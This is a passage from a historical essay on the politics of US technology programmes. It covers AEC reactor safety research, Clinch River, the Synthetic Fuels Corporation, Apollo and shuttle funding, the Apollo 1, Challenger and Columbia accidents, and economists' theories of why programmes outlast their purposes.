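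The most damaging witnesses worked for the Commission or its laboratories. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that reviewed the performance of safety systems, said the Commission was ignoring the advice of probably most of the knowledgeable people available to its regulators. His deputy, Robert Colmar, called the interim rules "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactors to run at reduced power until better data existed. Philip Rittenhouse, who had worked on the cancelled fuel-rod experiments, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his doubts. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor that had replaced Phillips in Idaho, testified that Shaw's division had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors.

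Shaw agreed that one could call this censoring. He said that reports by people working for the Commission should contain facts, not speculation. He insisted that the interim rules were adequate, but could not name any document he had consulted when writing his testimony.

Rosen had already lost his post and been given an advisory one, which he said he had to consider a promotion. Haire later lost his post too. The contractor denied that moving Haire was a reprisal, but its president had warned that employees might lose their positions if their comments soured relations with the Commission. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, could protect staff who had displeased Shaw only by moving them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control.

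The Commission had a reasonable engineering case. Its regulators considered a large pipe break very unlikely, assumed the worst about what would follow, and could order a plant to run at lower power if doubts remained. Other cooling experiments had matched predictions. Walker, who severely criticises the secrecy, judges that the technical problems turned out to be solvable. The final rules of December 1973 lowered the temperature limit by only 100°F. By then, however, the Commission had told its licensing boards to proceed with 17 new plants while the hearings continued, without waiting for the evidence it said it was gathering.

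The Commission's case on the budget also deserves some sympathy. In the late 1960s it told the budget office that many safety issues were unresolved and asked for more money for safety research. Budget officials asked why this research should grow when the Commission was already licensing reactors as safe. The manufacturers called much of the research unnecessary and thought that whoever had raised the questions should pay for the answers. A regulator in this position can get research money only by admitting doubts about what it has approved. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, came close to saying this in May 1971, when he told the Joint Committee that if the test results had been better, "we might not have been allowed to come up here asking for money".

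### Separating the regulator

In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, home of Oak Ridge, tried to take safety research away from Shaw's division. He failed because the Commission's chairman, James Schlesinger, and senior members of the Joint Committee defended Shaw. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who succeeded Schlesinger in 1973, moved safety research out of the division within months. She left Shaw in charge of the breeder reactor programme but soon obtained his resignation, and safety researchers in Idaho were reportedly "dancing in the streets".

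The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Promotion and research, including the breeder reactor, went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, the forerunner of the Department of Energy. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. The safety dispute had made the old arrangement hard to defend, but the Arab oil embargo of 1973 made reform urgent. Nixon wanted a separate regulator partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

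The new regulator had its own research office and no longer had to ask the builders of the breeder for data. A study group of physicists recommended a "greatly expanded" programme of reactor safety research in a summary that Physics Today printed in 1975. The Loss-of-Fluid Test first drained the coolant from a working nuclear core in December 1978, seven years behind the Phillips schedule. Three months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and about half its core melted. Research then expanded into damaged fuel, escaping radioactivity and hydrogen. It is uncertain how much of the growth came from the split, because the accident would have forced some of it under any arrangement.

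Making the regulator a separate agency did not ensure that it studied the right things. For years, the argument over safety had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. The containment held. Similar valve failures had happened at other plants, but neither the old Commission nor the new one had collected and circulated the reports.

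### Clinch River

The breeder programme's main project after 1974 was a demonstration plant on the Clinch River at Oak Ridge. According to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, the first estimate in 1970 was $400 million, and the nuclear industry agreed to pay more than half. Congress authorised the project at $699 million. The estimate had reached $3.4 billion by September 1982 (GAO, 1982) and $3.6 billion by December. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) noted that the $3.6 billion excluded the cost of the plutonium to fuel the reactor. By 1983 opponents were citing a cost of $8 billion.

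The project's estimated cost rose ninefold, from $400 million to $3.6 billion, partly because of inflation. Consumer prices had reached about two and a half times their 1970 level, and the later estimates also allowed for 8% inflation in each future year. After adjusting for inflation, the cost had still more than tripled. The government bore most of the overrun, and the industry's share of the cost shrank to 3%.

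The economic case for breeders had meanwhile weakened. Breeders make sense when uranium is scarce, and uranium becomes scarce only if utilities build many ordinary reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, and American utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978. The companies that stood to gain from breeders would probably have paid more than 3% if they had expected to need them soon. Supporters could still argue that the country would need breeders in the long run and should not lose the skills to build them.

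President Carter tried to end the project in 1977, mainly because he feared that trade in plutonium would spread nuclear weapons, but Congress kept funding it. Two years later, GAO (1979) concluded that the evidence favoured continuing if the country wanted a strong breeder research programme, though much of the dispute was about whether it did. Each year of work also made stopping more expensive. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) put the cost of cancellation at $152–350 million in 1979 and $248–422 million in 1981, not counting possible lawsuits. These sums were much less than the cost of finishing the plant, but they gave its supporters another argument for continuing.

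President Reagan supported the project from 1981, despite cutting much other civilian spending. Baker, who had once tried to protect safety research from the breeder, was now the Senate majority leader and one of the breeder's strongest defenders. His position was a plain case of distributive politics, in which legislators weigh local gains, here the plant and its jobs in Tennessee, against costs shared by taxpayers across the country.

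*The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that the Clinch River breeder reactor had survived in the Senate by one vote in September 1982, with three unsympathetic senators out of town. The House then removed its funding. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982) records that the Senate voted 49 to 48 to restore it. Environmentalists who feared plutonium and conservatives who disliked the subsidy now both opposed the project.

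The Energy Department tried to save the plant in 1983 by bringing in private investors. GAO's *Comments on a Plan for Obtaining Private Financing* (1983) warned that this would reduce spending in the short term but might raise the government's total cost. A Senate committee proposed $2.5 billion for construction under a version of the plan. On 26 October 1983 the full Senate refused further money by 56 votes to 40, and even Baker accepted that the project was finished. It had survived Carter's opposition and, for several years, a weakening economic case, but it ended when it needed billions of dollars for construction and its industrial partners would risk very little of their own money.

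### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help private companies make oil and gas from coal, shale and tar sands. It began with more money than Clinch River ever had, but Congress ended it much sooner. Time reported that the corporation's initial budget was $15 billion and that some experts had expected imported oil to reach $60 a barrel by the end of the decade. The corporation mainly offered loan guarantees and price guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the government would pay the difference if the market price fell below an agreed level.

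Oil prices weakened from mid-1982. Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* describes how companies then withdrew to limit their losses, until the corporation had almost no projects left to support. By early 1984 it had made one final commitment, of up to $120 million, to a coal gasification plant in California. In July 1985 it approved up to $720 million in principle for the Great Plains coal gasification plant in North Dakota. Two weeks later the Energy Department, which had guaranteed the plant's debt, blocked the deal because it doubted that the plant could keep running at a reasonable cost to taxpayers. The owners abandoned the project and, as GAO reported, defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan.

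Congress took back most of the corporation's unspent money in December 1985, and the corporation closed the following April. The Institute for Energy Research, which campaigns for free energy markets, says Congress was responding to a fall in the oil price to about $12 a barrel, but the price reached that low in the first half of 1986, after Congress had taken the money back. The slower decline in prices since 1982 had already removed most of the corporation's purpose, and pressure to balance the budget then led Congress to withdraw the money.

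The two programmes differed in who would lose if they ended. Clinch River had a site, signed contracts and the support of a powerful senator. The corporation could spend money only when companies proposed projects, and they stopped proposing them as oil got cheaper, which left few people with a reason to defend it. Anyone could also see from the oil price that the case for the corporation had weakened, whereas the breeder's benefits lay decades ahead and nobody could disprove them.

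The Great Plains plant, which did have workers and a site, kept operating after the corporation closed. The government took it over and sold it cheaply in 1988. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the plant was making money because its purchase price had been low and long-term contracts required its customers to pay more than the market rate for gas.

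## Apollo and the space shuttle, 1961 to 2003

Apollo lost most of its funding while it was succeeding, unlike Clinch River and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which lost their funding before they had delivered much.

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. Polls showed that most Americans opposed the expense. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014) says Kennedy paid little attention to the polls because his reasons were geopolitical. Congress agreed, and Apollo's spending grew more than tenfold in three years. The figures below, from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, are what NASA committed in each fiscal year, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The totals also include operations, overheads and tracking stations.

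| Fiscal year | Apollo total | Spacecraft | Saturn rockets | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 299 | 0 | 175 | 53 |
| 1962 | 881 | 83 | 386 | 252 |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 364 | 758 | 561 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 877 | 1,263 | 638 |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 1,010 | 1,434 | 215 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 1,201 | 1,543 | 29 |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 1,275 | 1,374 | 45 |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 1,035 | 976 | 21 |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 913 | 578 | 0 |
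| 1970 | 1,934 | 779 | 487 | 0 |
| 1971 | 1,112 | 398 | 189 | 0 |
| 1972 | 775 | 120 | 158 | 0 |
| 1973 | 180 | 57 | 26 | 0 |

NASA's share of all federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. Logsdon prefers to compare its budget with non-defence discretionary spending, the civilian part of the budget that Congress votes on each year, because NASA competes for that money. NASA's share of this spending was 19% in 1966, just above 8% when Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, and about 6% by mid-1973.

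NASA's budget began to fall well before anyone reached the Moon. Its appropriation peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history reproduced by Apollo Explorer. Apollo's spending peaked two years later and was 27% below that peak in fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first landing in July 1969. Some of the decline was planned, as NASA had finished most of its building work by 1966 and bought only enough first stages for 15 of its Saturn V Moon rockets. But a longer programme would have needed more rockets, and neither Congress nor President Johnson provided the money for them.

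### Why the coalition did not save Apollo

NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964 (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Contractors' employees brought the total to roughly 400,000. North American Aviation built the crew's spacecraft in California, Grumman built the lunar lander in New York, and Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V in New Orleans. NASA opened new centres or test sites in Texas, Florida and Mississippi. Spudis Lunar Resources' *Dick Nixon's Space Program* attributes the choice of Houston to two powerful Texas Democrats, Lyndon Johnson and Representative Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's appropriation.

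For a while Apollo was well protected. In 1967, with the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programmes growing, Congress cut NASA's request for fiscal 1968 by $517 million, to about $4.6 billion. Apollo lost only 2% of what NASA had asked for, while space science lost 22%, including a whole programme of Mars missions. Apollo Applications, which NASA had planned as the next use for Apollo's rockets and spacecraft, lost 31%. Johnson did not resist the cuts, because he now thought the federal deficit might reach $29 billion instead of $8.1 billion. Space science had contractors too, so Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon before 1970 probably protected Apollo more than the number of people it employed did.

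After the Moon landing in July 1969, that deadline no longer protected NASA's budget. An advisory group led by Vice-President Spiro Agnew concluded, in a report that NASA has republished, that the agency could land people on Mars within 15 years. Nixon rejected the idea. In a statement of March 1970 he said that space spending must find its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities", competing with everything else the government did. He told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that he saw support for space cuts in the polls and among the people he talked to. Logsdon regrets the result but allows that Nixon may have judged the public's wishes correctly. Clay Whitehead, a White House aide, said that neither NASA nor anyone else had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push space.

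NASA's leaders also chose to give up parts of Apollo, putting the agency's future ahead of the programme's continuation. *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (Callahan, 2014) reports Logsdon's finding that Paine agreed to surrender the Saturn V to free money for a space shuttle and a space station, and that NASA itself cancelled the last two Moon flights for the sake of the shuttle.

Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director of the White House budget office, gave Nixon another explanation in an August 1971 memorandum, *Future of NASA* (Weinberger, 1971). He wrote that the government cut the agency "because it is cuttable", not because it was doing a bad job. All of NASA's money was in the 28% of the federal budget that the government could readily control, which excluded interest on the national debt and many social benefits. By then Apollo had also lost most of its natural defenders to layoffs.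 NASA counted 270,000 people who had lost their jobs since the peak, about two thirds of the workforce, and people who have left an industry have little reason to lobby for its next contract.

### A shuttle without a destination

Instead of a mission to Mars, NASA got the space shuttle, a winged spacecraft that would carry crews and satellites into orbit, land on a runway and fly again. It was a *follow-on programme*, one that gives work to the laboratories, production lines or staff of a programme that is ending. In October 1970 George Low, then NASA's acting administrator, pointed out that a shuttle would let Nixon continue human spaceflight without committing to any major new goal. Logsdon calls this a winning argument.

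The White House budget office still wanted to know whether the shuttle would pay for itself. National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history by T. A. Heppenheimer, describes the calculation. Development spending would come in the 1970s and the savings in the 1980s, so the office discounted future savings by 10% a year. This made $1 billion saved in 1985 worth about $240 million in 1970 (1 ÷ 1.10¹⁵ ≈ 0.24). Because the savings came from replacing rockets that flew only once, the result depended mostly on how often the shuttle would fly. In August 1969 the office calculated that the shuttle would return 1.5% a year at 28 flights a year and 9% at 55, which gave the shuttle's supporters a good reason to forecast many flights.

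NASA paid three outside organisations to do the forecasting. The Aerospace Corporation collected lists of what NASA, the Air Force and a commercial satellite company hoped to launch, which came to 736 flights between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 a year. Even at that rate, developing, building and flying the shuttle would cost $18.3 billion, against $14.7 billion for launches on existing rockets. The whole saving came from the satellites, which Lockheed argued would be cheaper to build if weight mattered less and astronauts could check and repair them in orbit. This reduced the estimated cost of the satellites from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion, which put the shuttle $14 billion ahead overall. Mathematica, a consulting firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, then applied the 10% discount rate and found that the shuttle would break even at 506 flights, or 39 a year.

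The budget office's economists believed almost none of this. William Niskanen said that NASA's forecasts "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". The Air Force was about to replace its many small reconnaissance satellites with a few large ones. The owners of communications satellites did not want to test them in low orbit, and NASA manager Joseph McGolrick recalled that satellite users had no interest in getting old ones back. Donald Rice, the budget office's assistant director, called the estimated cost of $4.6 million a flight absurd. The sceptics were right by a wide margin, as the shuttle flew only 38 times by the end of 1990 and never more than nine times in a year.

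Mathematica's economists also had doubts. In an October 1971 memorandum reprinted in NASA's *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*, Morgenstern and his colleague Klaus Heiss called the demand for launches the main open problem. They still recommended a shuttle, but a cheaper one with throwaway fuel tanks and rockets strapped to its sides. They also advised NASA to base its case on who would use the shuttle rather than on who would be paid to build it.

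The budget office would not pay for NASA's original design, which would have cost about $10 billion to develop. It preferred a small shuttle, while NASA wanted one with a cargo bay 60 feet long. On 3 January 1972 the office's director, George Shultz, chose the large version, at an estimated $5.5 billion. Two NASA officials later recalled that Shultz had telephoned Morgenstern before deciding. But *After Apollo*, a review in The Space Review of Logsdon's book about these years, reports his conclusion that the economic arguments played no part in the final decision. Both accounts could be true if the economics helped to settle the shuttle's size after the decision to build one had been made on other grounds. Low's notes of a meeting with Nixon on 5 January support this reading. Nixon called the shuttle a good investment, then added that the country would have to build it even if it were not.

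### Jobs in California

Employment in states that Nixon needed to win in November 1972 may also have influenced the decision to build the shuttle. Documents from the time contain considerable evidence for this, but they don't support everything later writers have concluded.

Nixon discussed the shuttle and unemployment together. The archives' logs of his secretly recorded conversations list the topics but not the words spoken. Miller Center's *Tape Subject Log* for 5 May 1971 lists unemployment in "key states", NASA, and the importance of California among the topics of a meeting with three advisers, including Weinberger. Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2024), a revised log of the same conversation, also lists the shuttle under the aerospace industry. Another Miller Center log lists the shuttle next to unemployment in California and a task force on aerospace.

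Weinberger argued in his August memorandum that the shuttle and a nuclear rocket would preserve jobs for scientists and technicians who would struggle to find work elsewhere. But he put more weight on national prestige, and warned that cancelling the last Moon flights might confirm a belief that America's best years were over. Nixon agreed with the memorandum, according to a White House note in September. In November James Fletcher, Paine's successor as head of NASA, wrote that an early start on the shuttle would create 8,800 jobs by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973. He sent these figures to a White House aide who was monitoring unemployment in the aerospace industry. That autumn the Federation of Rocky Mountain States (1971) wrote to Nixon twice about the shuttle. According to Low's notes of the January meeting, Nixon repeated his concern for preserving the skills of aerospace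 workers.

The record that refers most openly to the election dates from after the decision. The Nixon Foundation's *Tape Subject Log* lists subcontracts, Grumman (a New York company), the election and three New York newspapers as subjects of a conversation Nixon had in August 1972, a few days after NASA had chosen North American Rockwell as the shuttle's prime contractor.

Most of the direct evidence about motive is later testimony. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's chief adviser on domestic policy, said in 1983, eleven years after the decision, that jobs in "battleground states" had been a very important consideration for Nixon. Heppenheimer calls the shuttle an election-year gift to the industry. Logsdon names jobs for California's aerospace workers as one of three motives, along with continuing human spaceflight and possible military uses. The documents show that jobs were one of Nixon's reasons,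 but not that he would have refused the shuttle without them. His remark that the country would have to build it anyway suggests that he might not have. Fletcher's 8,800 jobs were only about 3% of the number already lost, so the announcement could have mattered more to voters than the work itself. Spudis adds that politicians were using the space programme to help their home states long before Nixon, and that Democrats controlled the Congress that approved the money.

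### Two mortgages

Logsdon argues that the shuttle and the space station became "mortgages" on NASA's budget, payments the agency had to make before it could spend on anything else. The shuttle needed its launch crews, engineers and factories whether it flew four times a year or eight, so flying less often saved little. NASA's share of non-defence discretionary spending drifted between 6% and 4% from 1977 to 2002. The large fixed costs and shrinking share left less money for other projects.

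In December 1971 the budget office warned Nixon that the shuttle would dominate NASA for a decade, as Apollo had done, and would tend to leave uncrewed missions short of resources. The first clear case came in January 1973, when NASA announced that it would suspend work on an astronomy satellite, withdraw from communications satellites, end its research on nuclear propulsion and close a research station in Ohio. Shuttle development continued at a slower pace. These cuts were an example of displacement, the loss of other research because one programme has absorbed its people, equipment or money. In 1977 Nick MacNeil, an adviser to the incoming Carter administration, wrote that the shuttle had become "the end, rather than the means", and that the offices for science and aeronautics got whatever was left over.

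It is less certain that science would have had the money without the shuttle. Fletcher believed that Rice wanted to shrink NASA's budget to almost nothing. Logsdon also blames the failure to reduce ambitions to fit the budget. In 1990 a review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine proposed real growth of about 10% a year, which would have given NASA almost $40 billion in 2000, in that year's dollars. The actual budget was $13.6 billion.

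The shuttle came much closer than Apollo to having a self-sustaining budget. It was meant to make travel to orbit cheap and frequent, and it kept flying until 2011 even though it had plainly missed that goal by 1986. But it was the only American vehicle that could carry people into space, and presidents of both parties wanted to keep sending them. From 1998 the space station, which the House had come within one vote of cancelling, depended on it too. These were real uses, though the shuttle was the only option partly because it had left little money for an alternative.

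### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA investigated the accident itself, through a board chaired by Floyd Thompson, the director of its Langley research centre. The board could not find the exact source of the fire but thought it was most likely an electrical arc. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which nylon netting and other fittings burned fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so rising pressure held it shut. Even in normal conditions the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. Because the rocket held no fuel, nobody had classed the test as hazardous, and no fire or medical teams were standing by.

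The board listed many faults in design and workmanship. It concluded that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety" while it worked on the harder problems of space travel. The best evidence about schedules comes from an earlier review, separate from the board's report. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, reviewed North American Aviation's work and told the company that the work was late, over budget and poor in quality. Congress learned of this review only after the fire, when Senator Walter Mondale asked about it.

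NASA was in a hurry but well funded. The Apollo 1 fire happened in the middle of fiscal 1967, the programme's most expensive year, and the money made recovery easier. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable materials, protected the wiring and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. NASA launched no astronauts for 20 months but still met Kennedy's deadline. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, whose outside experts still report on NASA's safety.

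### Challenger

One link between money and the Challenger accident is the choice of boosters in 1972. The shuttle needed extra thrust at launch, from either liquid-fuelled or solid-fuelled rockets, and many at NASA preferred liquid. But the White House had limited development spending to $5.5 billion. NASA chose solid boosters after the estimate by March, according to the National Space Society history, was $6.21 billion with its preferred liquid boosters and $5.15 billion with solid ones.

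McDonnell Douglas, one of the competing contractors, had reviewed 2,128 solid rocket firings and found 13 failures of kinds that mattered for the shuttle. That is about 1 in 160 for each rocket, or 1 in 80 for a flight with two, before any improvements. The company thought the crew could usually escape such a failure, but might not have time if hot gas burned through the casing next to the fuel tank or the spacecraft. The joints between a large booster's segments were the main danger, and the company recommended sealing each with two rubber O-rings.

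Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two rubber O-rings, and on 28 January 1986 both O-rings in one joint failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its seven crew died. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, found that the joint's design was faulty and that cold had stiffened the rubber. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. The evening before the launch, they advised waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

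The commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already overstretched NASA, which had planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Crews were running short of time in the training simulators, and technicians took parts from one shuttle to repair another because NASA had put off buying spares so that it could pay for things it thought more urgent. The commission also described a "silent safety program". NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

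The target of 24 flights was left over from the economic case made in 1971. NASA had promised that the shuttle would replace nearly all other American rockets, so satellite owners were waiting for places on it and every delay made it look less economical.

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint and set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, and the Air Force went back to its own rockets for most launches. Flights resumed in September 1988, at no more than eight a year. Congress responded to the accident by giving the programme more money to pay for a replacement shuttle.

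### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, during re-entry, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Admiral Harold Gehman chaired and Logsdon served on, gave organisational causes as much weight as physical ones.

Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, including one three months before. The design requirements did not allow this, but with each safe landing it looked more like a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers did not pursue the requests because they had already concluded that foam could not do serious harm.

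The board found that the shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. In a passage that Logsdon quotes, the board described NASA as "straining to do too much with too little". The space station was also far over budget, and NASA's leaders had promised the White House and Congress to complete its core by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Classing the foam loss of October 2002 as a serious anomaly could have delayed the flights needed to meet the deadline.

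The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to control the shuttle's safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA founded an engineering and safety centre at Langley that could investigate problems without a programme's permission. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would retire once the station was complete, and it last flew in July 2011. NASA's next large rocket, the Space Launch System, reused the shuttle's engines and a version of its boosters.

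### Money or culture

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the best-known alternative to the view that budget pressure caused these accidents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she reports that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers analysed it, found an argument for why the joint was still safe and recorded the risk as acceptable, which made the next damaged ring look normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986, the people involved had spent years learning to accept evidence that would have alarmed a newcomer. Information also passed through so many reviews and summaries that senior officials saw little of the underlying doubt.

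Vaughan's account explains the final decisions better than money does. Postponing Challenger by a few days would have cost little compared with losing it, and pictures of Columbia's wing would have been cheap. NASA came to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring damage, as the Columbia board acknowledged in a chapter that drew heavily on her work. The Apollo fire also counts against the budget explanation, because it happened when NASA had more money than at almost any other time. After Challenger, the shuttle made 87 flights without losing a crew, many of them while its budget was falling. But two losses in 113 flights are too few to measure how much the budget changed the risk.

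Vaughan traces the culture of NASA's engineers partly to the budget bargains of the early 1970s, when the agency accepted a cheaper shuttle and promised that it would fly like an airliner. Tight budgets and schedules became so ordinary that people no longer saw them as pressure. A panel of the president's science advisers, led by Alexander Flax, had foreseen some of this in October 1971, warning that a project as large and risky as the shuttle, under a fixed budget ceiling for many years, did "not bode well for the future".

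The evidence fits a weaker claim, that promises made to win or keep funding turned into schedules, and that safety staff were too weak to challenge them. The schedule pressure came from Kennedy's deadline in Apollo, the promised flight rate before the Challenger accident, and the space station deadline before the Columbia accident. The last two came from defending a budget, but Kennedy's came from the race with the Soviet Union, so a well-funded programme with a deadline can also be dangerous. Funding affected the safety staff more directly. The 1986 commission found that there were too few of them and that they depended too much on the managers they were supposed to check. NASA responded by setting up an independent safety office at headquarters, but by 2003 the safety engineers at its field centres relied on the shuttle programme for most of their funding.

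## How scholars explained lasting programmes, 1961 to 2002

Between 1961 and 1991 a president, several economists and a political scientist tried to explain why government programmes outlast their purposes. They differed mainly about who keeps the money coming: the arms industry, the owners of idle factories, the officials, the contractors or the legislators. Each explanation implies something different about when a programme would lose its funding, so they can be tested against history, at least roughly.

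### Eisenhower's two warnings

In his farewell address on 17 January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, because makers of ploughshares could also make swords when the country needed them. The Cold War had created a permanent one, he said, and the country now spent more each year on military security than all its corporations earned in net income. He thought this industry was necessary but warned against its gaining "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*).

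A company that makes only missiles depends on the next defence budget far more than one that returns to making tractors after each war. The word "unsought" shows that Eisenhower did not assume a conspiracy. Influence could come simply from the number of cities and states that received the money. His second, less famous warning was that government contracts were replacing curiosity as the reason for doing science, and that public policy could become captive to a "scientific-technological elite".

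Eisenhower's *Farewell Address* (1961) names a danger but does not explain which programmes would last or for how long. An editor's introduction to the address says critics can fault him for overlooking how much his own nuclear policy had built up the military-industrial complex.

Later spending also fits the warning poorly. In *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, Roger Noll (2003), an economist at Stanford University, reports that federal spending on defence research, in 1996 dollars, rose from $8.1 billion in 1953 to a peak of $33.8 billion in 1964, then fell by 30% to $23.7 billion in 1976. It reached $48.7 billion in 1989 and, after the Soviet Union collapsed, was 21% lower by 2000. Noll found that presidents of both parties raised this spending when a foreign threat was prominent and the country was not deep in a conventional war. A complex able to set its own budget would have prevented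 both falls. Supporters of the spending may have limited them, since the 1976 low was still almost three times the 1953 level. But the economy had grown too, and by 2000 defence research took about 0.4% of GDP, the same as in 1953.

### Surplus capacity, and a hoax

The Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that arms spending helps prevent economic stagnation. In their account, large companies keep prices up while cutting costs, so profits grow faster than the owners can spend them or invest them well. Unless something absorbs this surplus, factories stand idle and unemployment rises. Public housing or hospitals could absorb it, but Baran and Sweezy thought wealthy interests would resist spending that competed with private business. Missiles do not compete with private products, and the government must keep replacing them as they become obsolete.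 By this reasoning, an open-ended goal is an advantage because the project can keep absorbing the surplus indefinitely.

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, agreed that the military economy had become permanent but thought it harmed the country. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) and *The Permanent War Economy* (1974), he argued that weapons work took engineers and investment that civilian industry needed, and left American manufacturers with ageing machinery. He is often listed as a supporter of Baran and Sweezy's idea, although they described military spending as absorbing capacity that would otherwise be idle. Melman also thought the pressure for more spending came from the Pentagon's managers, who behaved like the head office of a very large company and wanted more under their control.

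The timing of the spending counts against the surplus theory. If governments paid for open-ended projects to use up idle capacity, they should have spent most when capacity was idle. But American spending on defence research rose sharply during the Korean War, when only about 3% of workers were unemployed. In 1976, when nearly 8% were unemployed, it was at its lowest since the 1950s. The theory works better on a small scale, as when Nixon's aides counted the aerospace jobs that a shuttle would save.

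The best-known statement of the surplus theory is a hoax. In 1967 the Dial Press published *Report from Iron Mountain*, supposedly the leaked findings of a secret government group that had studied the consequences of permanent peace. Leonard Lewin, a New York writer, had made up the group and written the report as satire. Tinline's *The war system cannot be allowed to disappear* retells the story in the original's deadpan manner. The report's fictional experts conclude that war stabilises the economy by disposing of surpluses. They reject health care, education and housing as substitutes because these would not use up enough of the surplus, and suggest the space programme as a longer-lasting way to do so.

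According to Columbia Journalism Review, President Johnson's administration searched for such a report before concluding that it was a hoax. Lewin confessed in 1972, but some readers went on treating the report as genuine. His obituary in the Los Angeles Times (1999) recalls his complaint that leaked documents about the Vietnam War had begun to "read like parodies of 'Iron Mountain,' rather than the reverse". The report shows how familiar the surplus argument had become by 1967, but it is not evidence of how governments actually decide.

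### Niskanen's bureau

William Niskanen, the budget office economist who had not believed NASA's forecasts of shuttle flights, blamed officials for lasting programmes. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he started from the fact that the head of a government bureau cannot keep any profit but can gain a higher salary, a bigger reputation and more jobs to hand out. All of these tend to grow with the total budget. The legislature wants what the bureau produces but usually has only one supplier, and it does not know what the work costs. The bureau can therefore offer a whole programme at a single price, which the legislature must accept or reject.

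Suppose a laboratory runs experiments that cost $6 million each. The first is worth almost $10 million to the country, and each further one is worth $0.1 million less than the one before. The country should stop at 40, where the next experiment is worth no more than it costs. It would then have paid $240 million for research worth about $320 million, a net benefit of about $80 million. But the laboratory offers 80 experiments for $480 million. These are worth about $480 million in total, so legislators who must choose between 80 and none have no reason to refuse. The laboratory ends up twice the size it should be, and the loss on the extra 40 experiments cancels the benefit from the first 40.

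Niskanen's model holds only if the legislature cannot check costs or propose a smaller programme. Congress can do both, as its cuts to NASA in 1967 showed. Officials also do not always want the largest budget. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and NASA's leaders gave up parts of Apollo for the shuttle. Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the part of the budget they can spend as they choose than about the total. This revision fits NASA, which gave up current missions for control over its future. Even so, the theory better explains why a bureau might be too large than why it would outlast its purpose.

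### The follow-on imperative

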